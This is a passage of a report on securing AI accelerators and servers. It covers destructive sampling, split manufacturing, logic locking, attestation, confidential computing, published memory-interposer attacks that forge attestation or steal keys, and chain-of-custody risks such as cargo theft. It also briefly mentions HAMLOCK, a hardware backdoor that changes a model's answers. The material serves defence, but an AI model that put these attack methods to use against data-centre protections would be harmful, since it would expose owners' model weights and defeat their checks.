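At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, which a large AI company could afford, while destroying 30,000 would cost $900 million. Sampling also works less well if the inspection is imperfect. If it recognises only half of the altered chips, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%. If the attacker has used cells that look identical, no sample is large enough to reveal the change.

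Sampling is a good defence against a change to a photomask because every chip printed from the mask will have the change, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection works. However, sampling is likely to miss the tampering if a spy swaps only a few chips meant for a particular customer.

A customer can improve the chance of finding altered chips by sampling its own deliveries. Suppose a spy alters 100 chips out of a million and sends them all to a company that buys 10,000. A manufacturer that destructively inspects 300 chips from its total production has a 3% chance of finding an altered one. The customer has a 95% chance if it inspects 300 of its own chips, because 1% of them are altered. But if the spy needs only one altered chip among the 10,000, the customer's chance falls to 3%.

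The customer must also choose which chips to inspect itself, at random, after they arrive. Otherwise a dishonest supplier can send good chips for inspection and bad ones for use. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive inspection with this procedure, called cut-and-choose.

### Making a chip harder to alter

Designers can also try to keep the factory from knowing what to change. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper wires. Nobody at the first factory sees the complete circuit. But design software places connected parts close together to keep wires short, so an attacker can infer many of the missing connections from the parts' positions. In 2013 Rajendran and colleagues used this and similar clues to guess 96% of the missing connections correctly.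 Designers can move parts around to mislead an attacker, but this makes the chip somewhat slower. They also need a second factory that can align its wires precisely with another company's wafers, which is hard to find when TSMC dominates advanced manufacturing.

In logic locking, designers add gates that make the chip produce wrong outputs until its owner loads a secret key. The factory sees the locked circuit but doesn't know the key, which makes it harder to work out what the circuit does. In 2015 Subramanyan and colleagues showed how someone with the locked design and a working, unlocked chip could calculate the key. Their program chose inputs for which different keys would produce different outputs, then ruled out the keys that didn't match the real chip's outputs. It unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits, including circuits locked with each of the six methods they tried. Researchers have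 since proposed stronger locks and found ways around many of them.

Neither technique protects much against an attacker who doesn't need to understand the whole chip. An AI accelerator has thousands of identical multipliers, which makes them easy to recognise. Someone who wants them to wear out early can alter them without knowing what the rest of the circuit does.

A designer can instead leave no room for an attacker to add circuitry. Knechtel and colleagues tested this in a contest with layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams with 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours rearranging the layouts to keep trojans out, and three attackers spent 1,080 hours trying to insert them. The rules barred both sides from using filler cells, which occupy empty space but can be removed by an attacker. Even the best-defended layouts had some openings. The contest took place entirely in design software,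 and the attackers knew which parts of the circuit were sensitive, whereas a factory worker might have to find that out. The defences made the attackers' work harder, but a company can't rely on them alone.

### Comparing chips from different vendors

A company can also try to catch a trojan's effects without finding the trojan itself. It runs the same calculation on accelerators from two vendors and investigates any difference in the answers. Unlike a test before installation, this check runs while the chips do real work, so it can catch a trojan when the attacker uses it. It would expose a split backdoor such as HAMLOCK, because the altered model behaves normally on the other vendor's chip.

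The comparison fails if both chips have the same trojan. Rival accelerators often come from the same factory and may contain the same licensed design blocks, so using two brands does not guarantee independent supply chains. The comparison also misses a trojan that steals data or gives a program extra privileges without changing any answers.

Even accelerators that nobody has tampered with don't agree exactly, because they add numbers in different orders and round the results. One common 16-bit format can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049, so a chip that adds 1 to 2,048 twice rounds down each time and gets 2,048, while a chip that adds the two 1s first gets 2,050. In a language model, small differences like this can change a word, after which the two replies may have little in common. The company can avoid this problem by giving both chips the same preceding text and comparing the probabilities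 they assign to the next word. It still has to tolerate small differences, so a saboteur can try to keep the errors small enough to pass.

Running everything twice would double the computing bill, so a company would probably check a random sample of its work. If a trojan corrupts 500 answers and the company checks 1% of all its answers, it has a 99% chance of checking at least one bad one. If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, the chance is 1%.

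## Can a server prove that its hardware and firmware are genuine?

An owner who can't photograph every chip can use attestation, in which each device sends a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. The check takes seconds and does no damage, so a company can repeat it every time a server starts. But the report comes from the device that someone may have altered. It is only as trustworthy as the chip's root of trust, the small protected part that holds the secret keys and on which all later checks rely.

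### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an AI company wants to check an accelerator in a rented data centre before sending model weights there. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a random secret into fuses inside the chip. The chip uses this secret to calculate a private key and a matching public key. It signs reports with the private key, which never leaves the chip. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures but not to make new ones. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its chips.

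When the accelerator starts, its first instructions come from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite. They calculate a fingerprint of the boot loader, the first piece of replaceable firmware, and store it in a protected place before the boot loader runs. The boot loader then does the same for the main firmware. A fingerprint is a fixed-length number that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. For example, the boot loader's fingerprint might begin with 7c1e and the main firmware's with a93f.

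The company now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The accelerator puts the challenge and the fingerprints into a report, signs it and returns it with the certificate. The company uses a computer it trusts to check that the manufacturer issued the certificate and has not revoked it, that the signature is valid, and that the challenge is the one the company sent. It then compares the fingerprints with the manufacturer's reference measurements, a list of known-good fingerprints for each firmware release. They match, so the company sends the weights, encrypted with a key that it and the accelerator agreed on during the check.

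Suppose a technician has replaced the main firmware with a version that copies model weights. The boot loader is still genuine, and it fingerprints the new firmware before running it.

| Check | Genuine firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate | Valid | Valid |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Challenge | Matches | Matches |
| Boot loader (reference 7c1e) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
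| Main firmware (reference a93f) | a93f | d402 |
| Result | The company sends the weights | The company withholds them |

The boot loader records the altered firmware's fingerprint before the firmware runs, so the firmware can't prevent the recording. If it changes d402 to a93f in the finished report, the signature becomes invalid, and it can't make a new one without the private key. It could resend a report that the accelerator signed before the technician's visit, but that report contains an old challenge, and the chance that an old 256-bit challenge matches the new one is practically zero.

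Many chips also run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, a protection known as secure boot. A chip with secure boot would normally not have started the technician's version. Attestation is still useful on such a chip because it shows which signed version is running. An attacker may have installed an old signed release that has a well-known flaw.

A valid report from the accelerator covers only the accelerator. The network cards, drives and baseboard management controller (BMC) in the same server run their own firmware. The company needs a separate report and an up-to-date reference list for each, but some parts can't produce a report. Harmless updates cause mismatches until the company adds the new fingerprints to its list, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

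### DICE, SPDM, Caliptra and OpenTitan

Chip makers do not have to invent all this themselves. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, deals with the keys and fingerprints. A chip that follows it calculates a new secret for each stage of start-up:

next stage's secret = F(current stage's secret, next stage's fingerprint)

F is a one-way function, so firmware that receives a secret can't work out the earlier one. The current stage also signs a certificate for the next stage's key, which includes that stage's fingerprint. In the example, the altered firmware's fingerprint is d402, so it would receive a different secret and couldn't calculate the genuine version's key. The certificate for its own key would contain d402, which would reveal the alteration.

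SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from another industry body, DMTF, defines the messages two devices use to request a certificate, send a challenge, return signed measurements and agree on encryption keys. A server can therefore query an accelerator, a network card and a drive from three different makers in the same way.

Caliptra is a public design for a root of trust that a chip maker builds into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. It provides the read-only start-up code, takes the first fingerprints and derives the DICE keys. OpenTitan, a public design that Google and its partners launched in 2019, began as a separate security chip. Such a chip can check a server's start-up firmware before the main processor runs it. Outsiders can search both designs for mistakes, but a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design.

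Support varies among accelerators. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre accelerators use SPDM for attestation and key agreement, and Nvidia publishes reference measurements for their firmware. All four of Caliptra's founders design AI accelerators, but their products do not necessarily contain Caliptra, so a buyer has to ask about each model. OpenTitan is more relevant to the board around the accelerator than to the accelerator itself.

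### Confidential computing on an accelerator

Attestation lets a company check what is running on a remote server. Confidential computing is meant to keep the server's operator from reading the data the company sends there. The main processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypting its memory and blocking access from the rest of the server, including the operating system. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines.

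On a server with Nvidia accelerators, the company first obtains attestations from the processor and the accelerator. It then sends the encrypted weights to its protected virtual machine, which decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator over another encrypted link. While the accelerator is in confidential mode, the rest of the server can't read its memory. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority for AI security.

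This arrangement makes the security of the weights depend on two chips, the processor and the accelerator. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell because its memory isolation and code checks rely on the processor's TEE instead of being controlled by the accelerator itself. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore get the weights without attacking the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues also object that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

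Nvidia designed confidential mode mainly for cloud customers who worry about hackers and curious administrators, and it improves their protection considerably. The SL5 draft addresses attacks by the most capable states, which can also send someone into the building. Confidential mode can do what Nvidia promises and still be inadequate against these attackers.

### What the SL5 draft wants from accelerators

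Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker fully controls the rest of the server. Their main requirements are these:

| Requirement | Attack it should stop |
|---|---|
| An identity key fixed in the hardware, in storage the rest of the server can't read | Another device posing as the accelerator |
| No firmware without the manufacturer's signature | Altered firmware |
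| Memory isolation that only the accelerator controls | A hacked operating system reading the weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators, which verify each other directly | An interposer on a link |
| Protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, possibly by erasing it | Probing the chip or its memory |
| No program without an approved signature | Code that copies the weights |

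For memory isolation to work, the accelerator has to block the server's access to the relevant memory before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it restores access. A gap of a fraction of a second would let a malicious program read the contents.

Signing programs is not enough either, because an attacker may be able to combine harmless ones to do harm. One approved program might copy a block of memory, and another might send a block of memory to the user as an answer. Running them in the wrong order could send weights to the user. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism to prevent it. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could check that programs run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers could join many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these leak nothing, whether run separately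 or together. The second method does not need the chip maker's help but may make the company's software more complicated.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, shows how some of this could work. The owner encrypts the model, data and programs, and the server passes them to the accelerator. The accelerator takes exclusive control of a region of its memory, decrypts the material there, checks that the tasks are the ones the owner approved, and encrypts the results before releasing the memory. The main processor never has access to the unencrypted weights, so the owner doesn't have to trust it. Tests with the language models Llama 2 and Llama 3 reported little loss of speed. But customers would still have to trust the accelerator and its maker, and the design is not available as a product.

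Accelerator makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so the draft urges AI companies to negotiate them years in advance and write them into purchase contracts. On delivery, the company would test a sample of the accelerators, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A company that designs its own chips, such as Google, can add the features to its plans. Others have to persuade a supplier whose other customers may not want to pay for the features.

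### Four attacks on a server's memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD servers by fitting interposers between the processor and a memory module. The attacks work because these processors leave out some protections when they encrypt memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, traces two of the attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, to encryption "without integrity or freshness protection". Integrity protection would let the processor detect altered data, and freshness protection would let it detect old data.

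WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data. Because the processor encrypts the same data at the same place in memory the same way every time, an observer who knows some of the data can compile what Intel (2025) describes as a dictionary for translating the encrypted version back. Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory so that the processor accepts old or misplaced data as current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing.

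| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What it broke | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access; older DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Secrecy of Intel SGX memory; attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, but a newer mode gives some protection |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access; DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
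| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system; current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; trust in Nvidia's attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software; DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Secrecy and attestation on Intel TDX; protected machines on AMD SEV-SNP | Both companies had put earlier interposer attacks out of scope |

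According to Intel's security announcement of October 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM affected third-generation Xeon processors, while TEE.fail extended the listening attack to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. A device that can listen to a server's memory now costs much less than the roughly $170,000 cited in earlier research.

TEE.fail is worse than a break-in at one server because it can yield attestation keys. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes. Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a valid report for an unprotected machine, and a customer who checks the report will send its secrets to that machine. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only if it learns of the theft.

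SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail can also undermine attestation on Nvidia's accelerators, and the researchers did not need to open an Nvidia chip to do it. Confidential computing on these accelerators relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, so an attacker who can forge the processor's report can convince a customer that its model is running under protection when it isn't. Thiergart and colleagues criticise this dependence in Blackwell.

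De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to forge an attestation without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine, which could have contained any backdoor, and replaced the stored fingerprint of its software with a trusted machine's. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint. They also switched another customer's machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory in readable form and restore it without leaving a trace. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger optional mode would stop them from tampering with another customer's machine, but not from forging the report about their own.

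De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be a dishonest technician or a government that compels the data centre to give access. An attacker could also plant the interposer, or swap in an altered memory module, while the server is being shipped to the buyer. The attack also requires control of the server's software, so a spy who intercepts a shipment to an AI company that runs its own data centre would have to hack into the server afterwards. The operator of a rented data centre already has both physical access and control of the software, and is the party that confidential computing is supposed to guard against.

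All four attacks targeted the main processor's memory, which comes in modules that plug into slots a technician can reach. A leading accelerator's memory is sealed inside the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer. Nvidia left this memory unencrypted on Hopper because it considers the memory hard enough to reach. But the weights are still exposed when they pass through the main processor's memory on their way to the accelerator. A design like Ascend-CC should prevent that, because anyone intercepting data there would record only encrypted weights.

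### Can anyone fix this?

Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. Intel recommends using an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop later showed that a similar mode does not prevent every forgery.

A complete repair requires freshness, which the processor could provide by giving each block of memory a version number that increases with every change. Old data would then have the wrong number. But an attacker could replace the numbers as well, so the processor would have to protect them with further numbers, and so on up to one that it keeps inside the chip. Early versions of SGX worked this way for 128 megabytes of memory. A server with a terabyte has about 8,000 times as much, and storing the numbers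 takes up space while checking them slows every access. Intel and AMD left freshness out so that they could encrypt the large memories that cloud servers need.

AMD and Intel treat physical attacks as the owner's responsibility. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel did not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

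That defence is fair to engineers who read technical papers but less so to customers. Suppliers promote confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. If physical attacks are excluded, it protects customers only from a provider that attacks through software. Intel does offer one practical safeguard, which lets a data-centre operator show during attestation which machines it controls. A customer can then refuse a valid report from an unknown machine and accept only reports from machines in buildings it has reason to trust. This limits the use of a stolen key, but it doesn't help if the attacker is the operator's own technician.

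AMD announced a chip with built-in physical protection on 12 November 2026. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a second piece of silicon full of sensors covers the back of the main chip, and the device will not start if someone has damaged or removed the cover. The back matters because attackers can read signals through it with optical equipment. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD called one such attack on an older family of chips outside the threat model and suggested a tamper-responsive enclosure.

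The new protection covers three Versal chips, the 2VE3358TR, 2VE3558TR and 2VE3858TR, which combine processors with circuits that customers can reconfigure. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists their markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. AMD has not announced the protection for the EPYC processors that SEV-SNP runs on or for its Instinct AI accelerators. The fastest Versal chip of the three performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a fifth of the rate of Nvidia's H100. AMD expects to supply samples of the chips in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

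Protecting the back of the chip would not have stopped any of the four memory attacks, because the interposers sat outside the processor. This protection would be more useful in a tamper-proof module for storing and using model weights, a measure that the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked eighth in importance. The module would keep the keys, memory and calculations behind the same barrier, so no readable data would cross an exposed connection.

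### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation measures firmware, so it does not detect a hardware trojan, which is part of the circuit. An accelerator with multipliers rewired to wear out early runs the same firmware as a sound one and sends an identical report. The same is true of an accelerator containing HAMLOCK's circuit for changing a model's answers. A trojan in the root of trust would be worse, because it could leak the private key or record false fingerprints.

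A dishonest manufacturer could sell a tampered server that passes every check. It issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference measurements, so it could put a backdoor into an official release and list the result as genuine. One dishonest employee might do the same if nobody reviewed the release. The risk is lower if the manufacturer publishes the firmware's source code and outsiders can rebuild the firmware from it and get the same fingerprint as the official release. They could then search the code for a backdoor, although they may miss one that looks like an ordinary mistake.

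Someone who steals a manufacturer's firmware-signing key can make accelerators accept malicious firmware. That firmware's fingerprint will still be missing from the reference list, so a company that compares fingerprints is safer than one that checks only for a valid signature. Comparing fingerprints doesn't help if the thief has an attestation key, because he can then put any fingerprint in the report. In 2022 hackers stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software, and criminals soon used them to disguise malicious programs. Those certificates were not for attestation, but the theft is a reason not to assume that attestation keys are safe.

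Genuine firmware can also have a flaw that its maker doesn't know about. Every server with the critical BMC flaw that Eclypsium disclosed in 2025 could have been running exactly the firmware its manufacturer intended. Two recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP show that genuine processors can have such flaws too, and neither attack needs an interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud operator can use software alone to stop the processor from setting up its memory protections properly. The operator can then read or change a customer's protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how software with high privileges can extract data from protected virtual machines, a flaw to which AMD assigned a CVE. Customers can install fixes once they exist, but until someone discovers the flaw, the vulnerable version is the one on the reference list.

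The report also becomes outdated. It records what the accelerator loaded at start-up, so an attacker can change model weights in memory an hour later without altering any firmware fingerprint. The SL5 draft calls for continuous checks and a log that nobody can secretly edit. More frequent checks shorten the time altered firmware can run undetected, but they catch changed weights only if the company measures the weights too.

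A genuine accelerator may be installed in an altered server. The accelerator's signed report does not show whether there is an interposer beside the processor or an extra device on the management network, or whether a technician has opened the case. The company can learn about these only by inspecting the machine and tracking who has handled it.

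## How can equipment be kept under control from factory to data centre?

A chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of equipment, when, and what they did to it. It helps a company work out who had a chance to tamper with a server and which machines to check again. Suppose an AI company orders 1,000 servers, each with eight accelerators and costing $400,000.

| Step | Control | Evidence it produces | How it can fail |
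|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Check their owners, factories and security | Supplier list, audit reports | A supplier later changes owner or factory |
| Contract | Pass security terms down to subcontractors | Signed terms, agreed tests | A distant subcontractor ignores them |
| Assembly | List every part | Signed platform certificate | Someone altered a part before the factory listed it |
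| Transport | Seals, trackers, escorts | Seal numbers, location log | Thieves forge papers, spies copy seals |
| Arrival | Compare seals, look inside | Photographs, X-rays | The altered part looks right |
| Quarantine | Check parts and firmware on an isolated network | Test results | An implant stays dormant |
| Repairs | Fit checked spares | Updated certificate | A technician lists an altered part as genuine |
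| Disposal | Erase or destroy storage | Record for each serial number | Someone overlooks a drive or sells it |

### Choosing suppliers and setting terms

For most supply-chain controls, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues refers to NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), a guide mainly for US federal agencies. The draft is therefore much more specific about accelerators than about the other parts of a server.

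The company starts by listing its suppliers, what each one provides and how much harm a compromised part could do. A maker of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) needs closer scrutiny than a maker of metal racks. The scrutiny has to continue after the company signs the contract, because a supplier may change owners or move production. NIST recommends watching for announcements of mergers and other changes of control.

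The AI company has a contract only with the server maker. The server maker may buy power supplies from one firm, which buys the controllers from another, which hires a contractor to write the firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want each company to impose the same security terms on its own suppliers, and the AI company to investigate even fourth- and fifth-level suppliers. The AI company still depends on every company in between to enforce the terms.

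NIST advises buyers to state in the contract what evidence they will accept and how they will verify it. A promise of "secure firmware" is hard to enforce. A better clause would require a signed fingerprint of every firmware release and let the buyer's engineers test 20 servers before payment.

NIST also recommends personnel checks for contractors and for shipping and receiving staff. Thiergart and colleagues go further and assign their sensitivity levels to outside engineers who develop critical parts. But a company buying 1,000 servers is a small customer for Nvidia, so it is unlikely to get Nvidia's engineers to fill in its disclosure forms.

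### A signed list of parts

A server maker can record a finished machine's parts in a platform certificate, a file that it signs and ties to a key in that server. The key usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the main board. In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried out such certificates on laptops and ordinary servers.

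Dell's checking program works without an internet connection. It confirms that Dell signed the certificate, then sends a challenge that the BMC can answer only with the server's own private key. If the signature or the answer is wrong, the program stops. Otherwise it lists the parts now in the server and compares them with the list in the certificate.

| What someone did to the server | Does the comparison reveal it? |
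|---|---|
| Removed a memory module | Yes, if the certificate lists it |
| Swapped in a network card with a different serial number | Yes, if the certificate lists the number |
| Fitted an altered card that reports the original serial number | No, unless the card must prove its identity with a key |
| Added an interposer that does not report its presence | No |
| Altered a part before the factory listed it | No |

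Parts with their own cryptographic keys are harder to imitate. The Seagate drives that Diamond and colleagues tested sign a fresh challenge and report their firmware's fingerprint, much as an accelerator does in attestation.

Diamond and colleagues tested whether the checks would catch a swapped part by giving Intel's program the parts file of a different computer, and it correctly reported a failure. They also changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and their monitoring system detected the change. These tests show that the programs catch a mismatch that nobody has tried to disguise. The tests didn't include an altered part designed to pass as the original, and Diamond and colleagues say that their work was not a "red-team exercise", in which testers play the attacker.

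SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management* reports that the NSA recommends a process based on TPMs and platform certificates for computers in national security systems. An AI company has to ask for the certificates before production, because the factory creates them. It also has to ask which parts they cover, since a certificate might omit the accelerators and network cards, which are among the parts a spy would most like to alter.

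### Hiding the customer and choosing at random

A spy who wants to tamper with one company's servers has to know which servers it will receive. NIST's *SR-5 Acquisition Strategies, Tools, and Methods* suggests hiding what a system is for and using "blind or filtered buys", which withhold some or all of the buyer's details from the supplier.

Suppose a factory makes 50,000 identical servers, of which 1,000 will go to the AI company. A spy who knows which ones they are needs to alter only one. A spy who doesn't know has to alter about 150 to have a 95% chance that at least one reaches the company. On average, 147 of those would go to other customers, any of whom might discover the change and expose the operation.

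Hiding the buyer is difficult. Few companies order AI servers by the thousand, and export controls give sellers reason to distrust a buyer who conceals the final user, because smugglers do the same. The special security features in the SL5 draft would also make a company's accelerators easy to recognise. A more realistic option is to order a standard model and have the manufacturer assign particular machines to customers just before shipping.

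The company can also wait until after delivery to choose at random which servers will handle its most valuable model weights. If it chooses 50 of its 1,000 servers, a spy who has altered five has only a 23% chance of getting at least one into that group. He would have to alter 57 for a 95% chance, and an inspector who opened 50 servers at random would then have the same chance of opening an altered one. Random choice doesn't help if the spy has altered every server, or if access to any one of them is enough for him.

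### Thefts on the road

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of AI data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises an NBC investigation. In one case, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up a few days later without its $13 million load. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas vanished after a similar collision, and someone had manipulated a GPS tracker.

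Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* also reports a $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada, and says the gangs use hacking and phishing as well. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) had described staged collisions in August, so some thefts may appear in more than one report.

Thieves can steal a shipment without force. Fortune (2026) reported in March that they also pose as freight brokers, forge shipping documents and give their drivers false credentials. A warehouse worker who trusts the papers will release the load and record a normal handover, so the chain of custody will look intact until the real driver arrives. The company can make this fraud harder by sending the driver's name and a one-time code to the warehouse separately from the shipping documents.

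Equipment is also at risk while it awaits delivery. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse the day before they were due at Supermicro, according to Rogelberg's *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (2026).

These were thefts for profit. David Warrick of Overhaul, a firm that tracks cargo risks, told Fortune that thieves resell AI equipment on the black market because demand is so high. According to Overhaul's figures, which Rogelberg cites, AI-related thefts have risen 34% since 2024 and the value of the stolen goods has risen by more than 110%, so the average theft is worth over 50% more. Verisk CargoNet (2026) estimated losses from all cargo theft at more than $359 million in the first half of the year.

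A spy who wants to tamper with a server needs the buyer to receive it and suspect nothing. A truck that arrives three hours late with its full load, an intact seal and a gap in its location log is therefore a more worrying sign of tampering than an empty trailer. Thefts of AI equipment still show that outsiders can learn which trucks carry it, get past an escort and interfere with a tracker. An intelligence service could do the same, tamper with the equipment and let the delivery continue.

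At $13 million a load, the company's order would fill about 31 trucks. NBC counted about two dozen thefts across the United States since last year, so the company will probably receive every truck. If police recover a stolen load, the company should treat the servers as suspect, because nobody knows who handled them. In June, for example, the authorities recovered $1 million worth of stolen data-centre equipment at a truck stop near Chicago, as Morales (2026) reported in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*.

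### Inspection and quarantine

When the servers arrive, staff compare the seal numbers with those the factory sent separately. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The simplest inspection is to open each server and compare its boards with photographs of those in a trusted server. If two technicians need an hour for each machine, 1,000 servers take 2,000 working hours, or about one person's working year. That is cheap for a $400 million order, but comparing boards with photographs won't reveal a change inside a chip.

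Diamond and colleagues recommend connecting new machines only to a quarantine network until they pass their tests. The company checks the platform certificates, compares the firmware with reference measurements and watches for unexpected attempts to connect to outside networks. For the most sensitive servers, it could also rewrite the BMC's firmware with external equipment.

Servers lose value while they sit idle in quarantine. If 1,000 servers cost $400 million and last five years, they lose about $220,000 in value each day, so a two-week quarantine would cost about $3 million, less than 1% of their price. But one of the NSA's implants first made contact several months after installation, and no company will leave such expensive servers idle that long. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring the servers after putting them into use.

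### Repairs and disposal

Repairs undo some of the work of inspection because they bring new parts into servers that have already passed. In 2024 Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a company with 8,000 accelerators would have more than 700 such faults a year. A restart fixes some faults, but many require a replacement part.

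After a part is replaced, the server no longer matches its original certificate. Diamond and colleagues describe two remedies. The owner can issue a "delta" certificate that records only the change, or, with Dell servers, the manufacturer's technician can create a new parts list for Dell to sign. Either way, a dishonest technician could fit an altered part and have it listed as genuine. The company should therefore have someone else check the part before anyone signs the certificate or list.

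NIST says that outside maintenance workers must meet the same security requirements as the company's own staff, and that a company may limit when and where they work. The company can also buy spares with the original order, put them through the same checks and lock them away. When a server fails, an employee picks a spare at random, so the technician can't choose which one to fit. If the spares run out, the company may be tempted to buy from an unknown dealer, whose stock could include stolen or counterfeit parts.

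At the end of a server's life, the company has to erase or destroy every component that may hold data, including the BMC's storage, and record each serial number. Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, and some of the old equipment was resold with customers' information still on it. In 2022 the business paid $35 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI company that made the same mistake could expose model weights or passwords. Encrypting the drives from the start would limit the damage.

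### Suppliers that are hard to replace

A buyer can't credibly threaten to reject a suspicious shipment if it has no other supplier. Nvidia sells most accelerators. Nvidia and its main rivals all rely on Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the stacked memory used in accelerators.

Dependence on Taiwan is mainly a risk to supply, since a war or blockade could stop deliveries. It also means that customers would have few alternatives if they discovered tampering at TSMC, though it isn't evidence that any has happened.

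IAPS also calls the dependence on Chinese-made components a "chokepoint" that an adversary could exploit. It wants the US Commerce Department to map which parts of AI data centres come from China and then discourage their use. According to the trade association IPC, China makes more than half of the world's printed circuit boards, and American factories make about 4%. The market-research firm LightCounting counted seven Chinese companies among the ten largest makers of optical transceivers in 2023. These modules turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over glass fibre. China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, which many data centres use for backup power.

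These figures cover whole industries rather than AI data centres, and "Chinese" can describe either the company or the place of manufacture. Some Chinese transceiver makers have factories in Thailand, while American and Taiwanese companies make parts in China. Buyers may therefore learn little from a country-of-origin label about who controls the design or the firmware.

Replacing every Chinese part would be slow and expensive, so a company should begin with those that run firmware and connect to a network, and leave metal racks and pipes until later. An attacker who controls a cooling or power system could shut down a whole site. A transceiver handles all the traffic on its link, though it could not read encrypted data. A circuit board has no firmware of its own, but it can hide an extra component.

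### Would other suppliers be safer?

| Option | Cost | Delay | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy domestic parts | 5% to 20% more for chips made in Arizona; unclear for other parts | Until at least 2028 for production entirely in the US | Domestic insiders, imported small parts |
| Add a second supplier | Extra software, testing and vetting | Probably months | Shared factories and memory makers |
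| Design accelerators in-house | Typically hundreds of millions of dollars | Two years or more | The factory, licensed designs, the company's own insiders |

Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, gave the estimate for Arizona in July 2025. Manufacturing is only a small part of an accelerator's price, so the extra cost to the buyer could be modest. Domestic production shortens the journey to the data centre and makes it easier for American authorities to investigate, but spies can still get jobs at American factories. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme accredits secure chip suppliers, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government.

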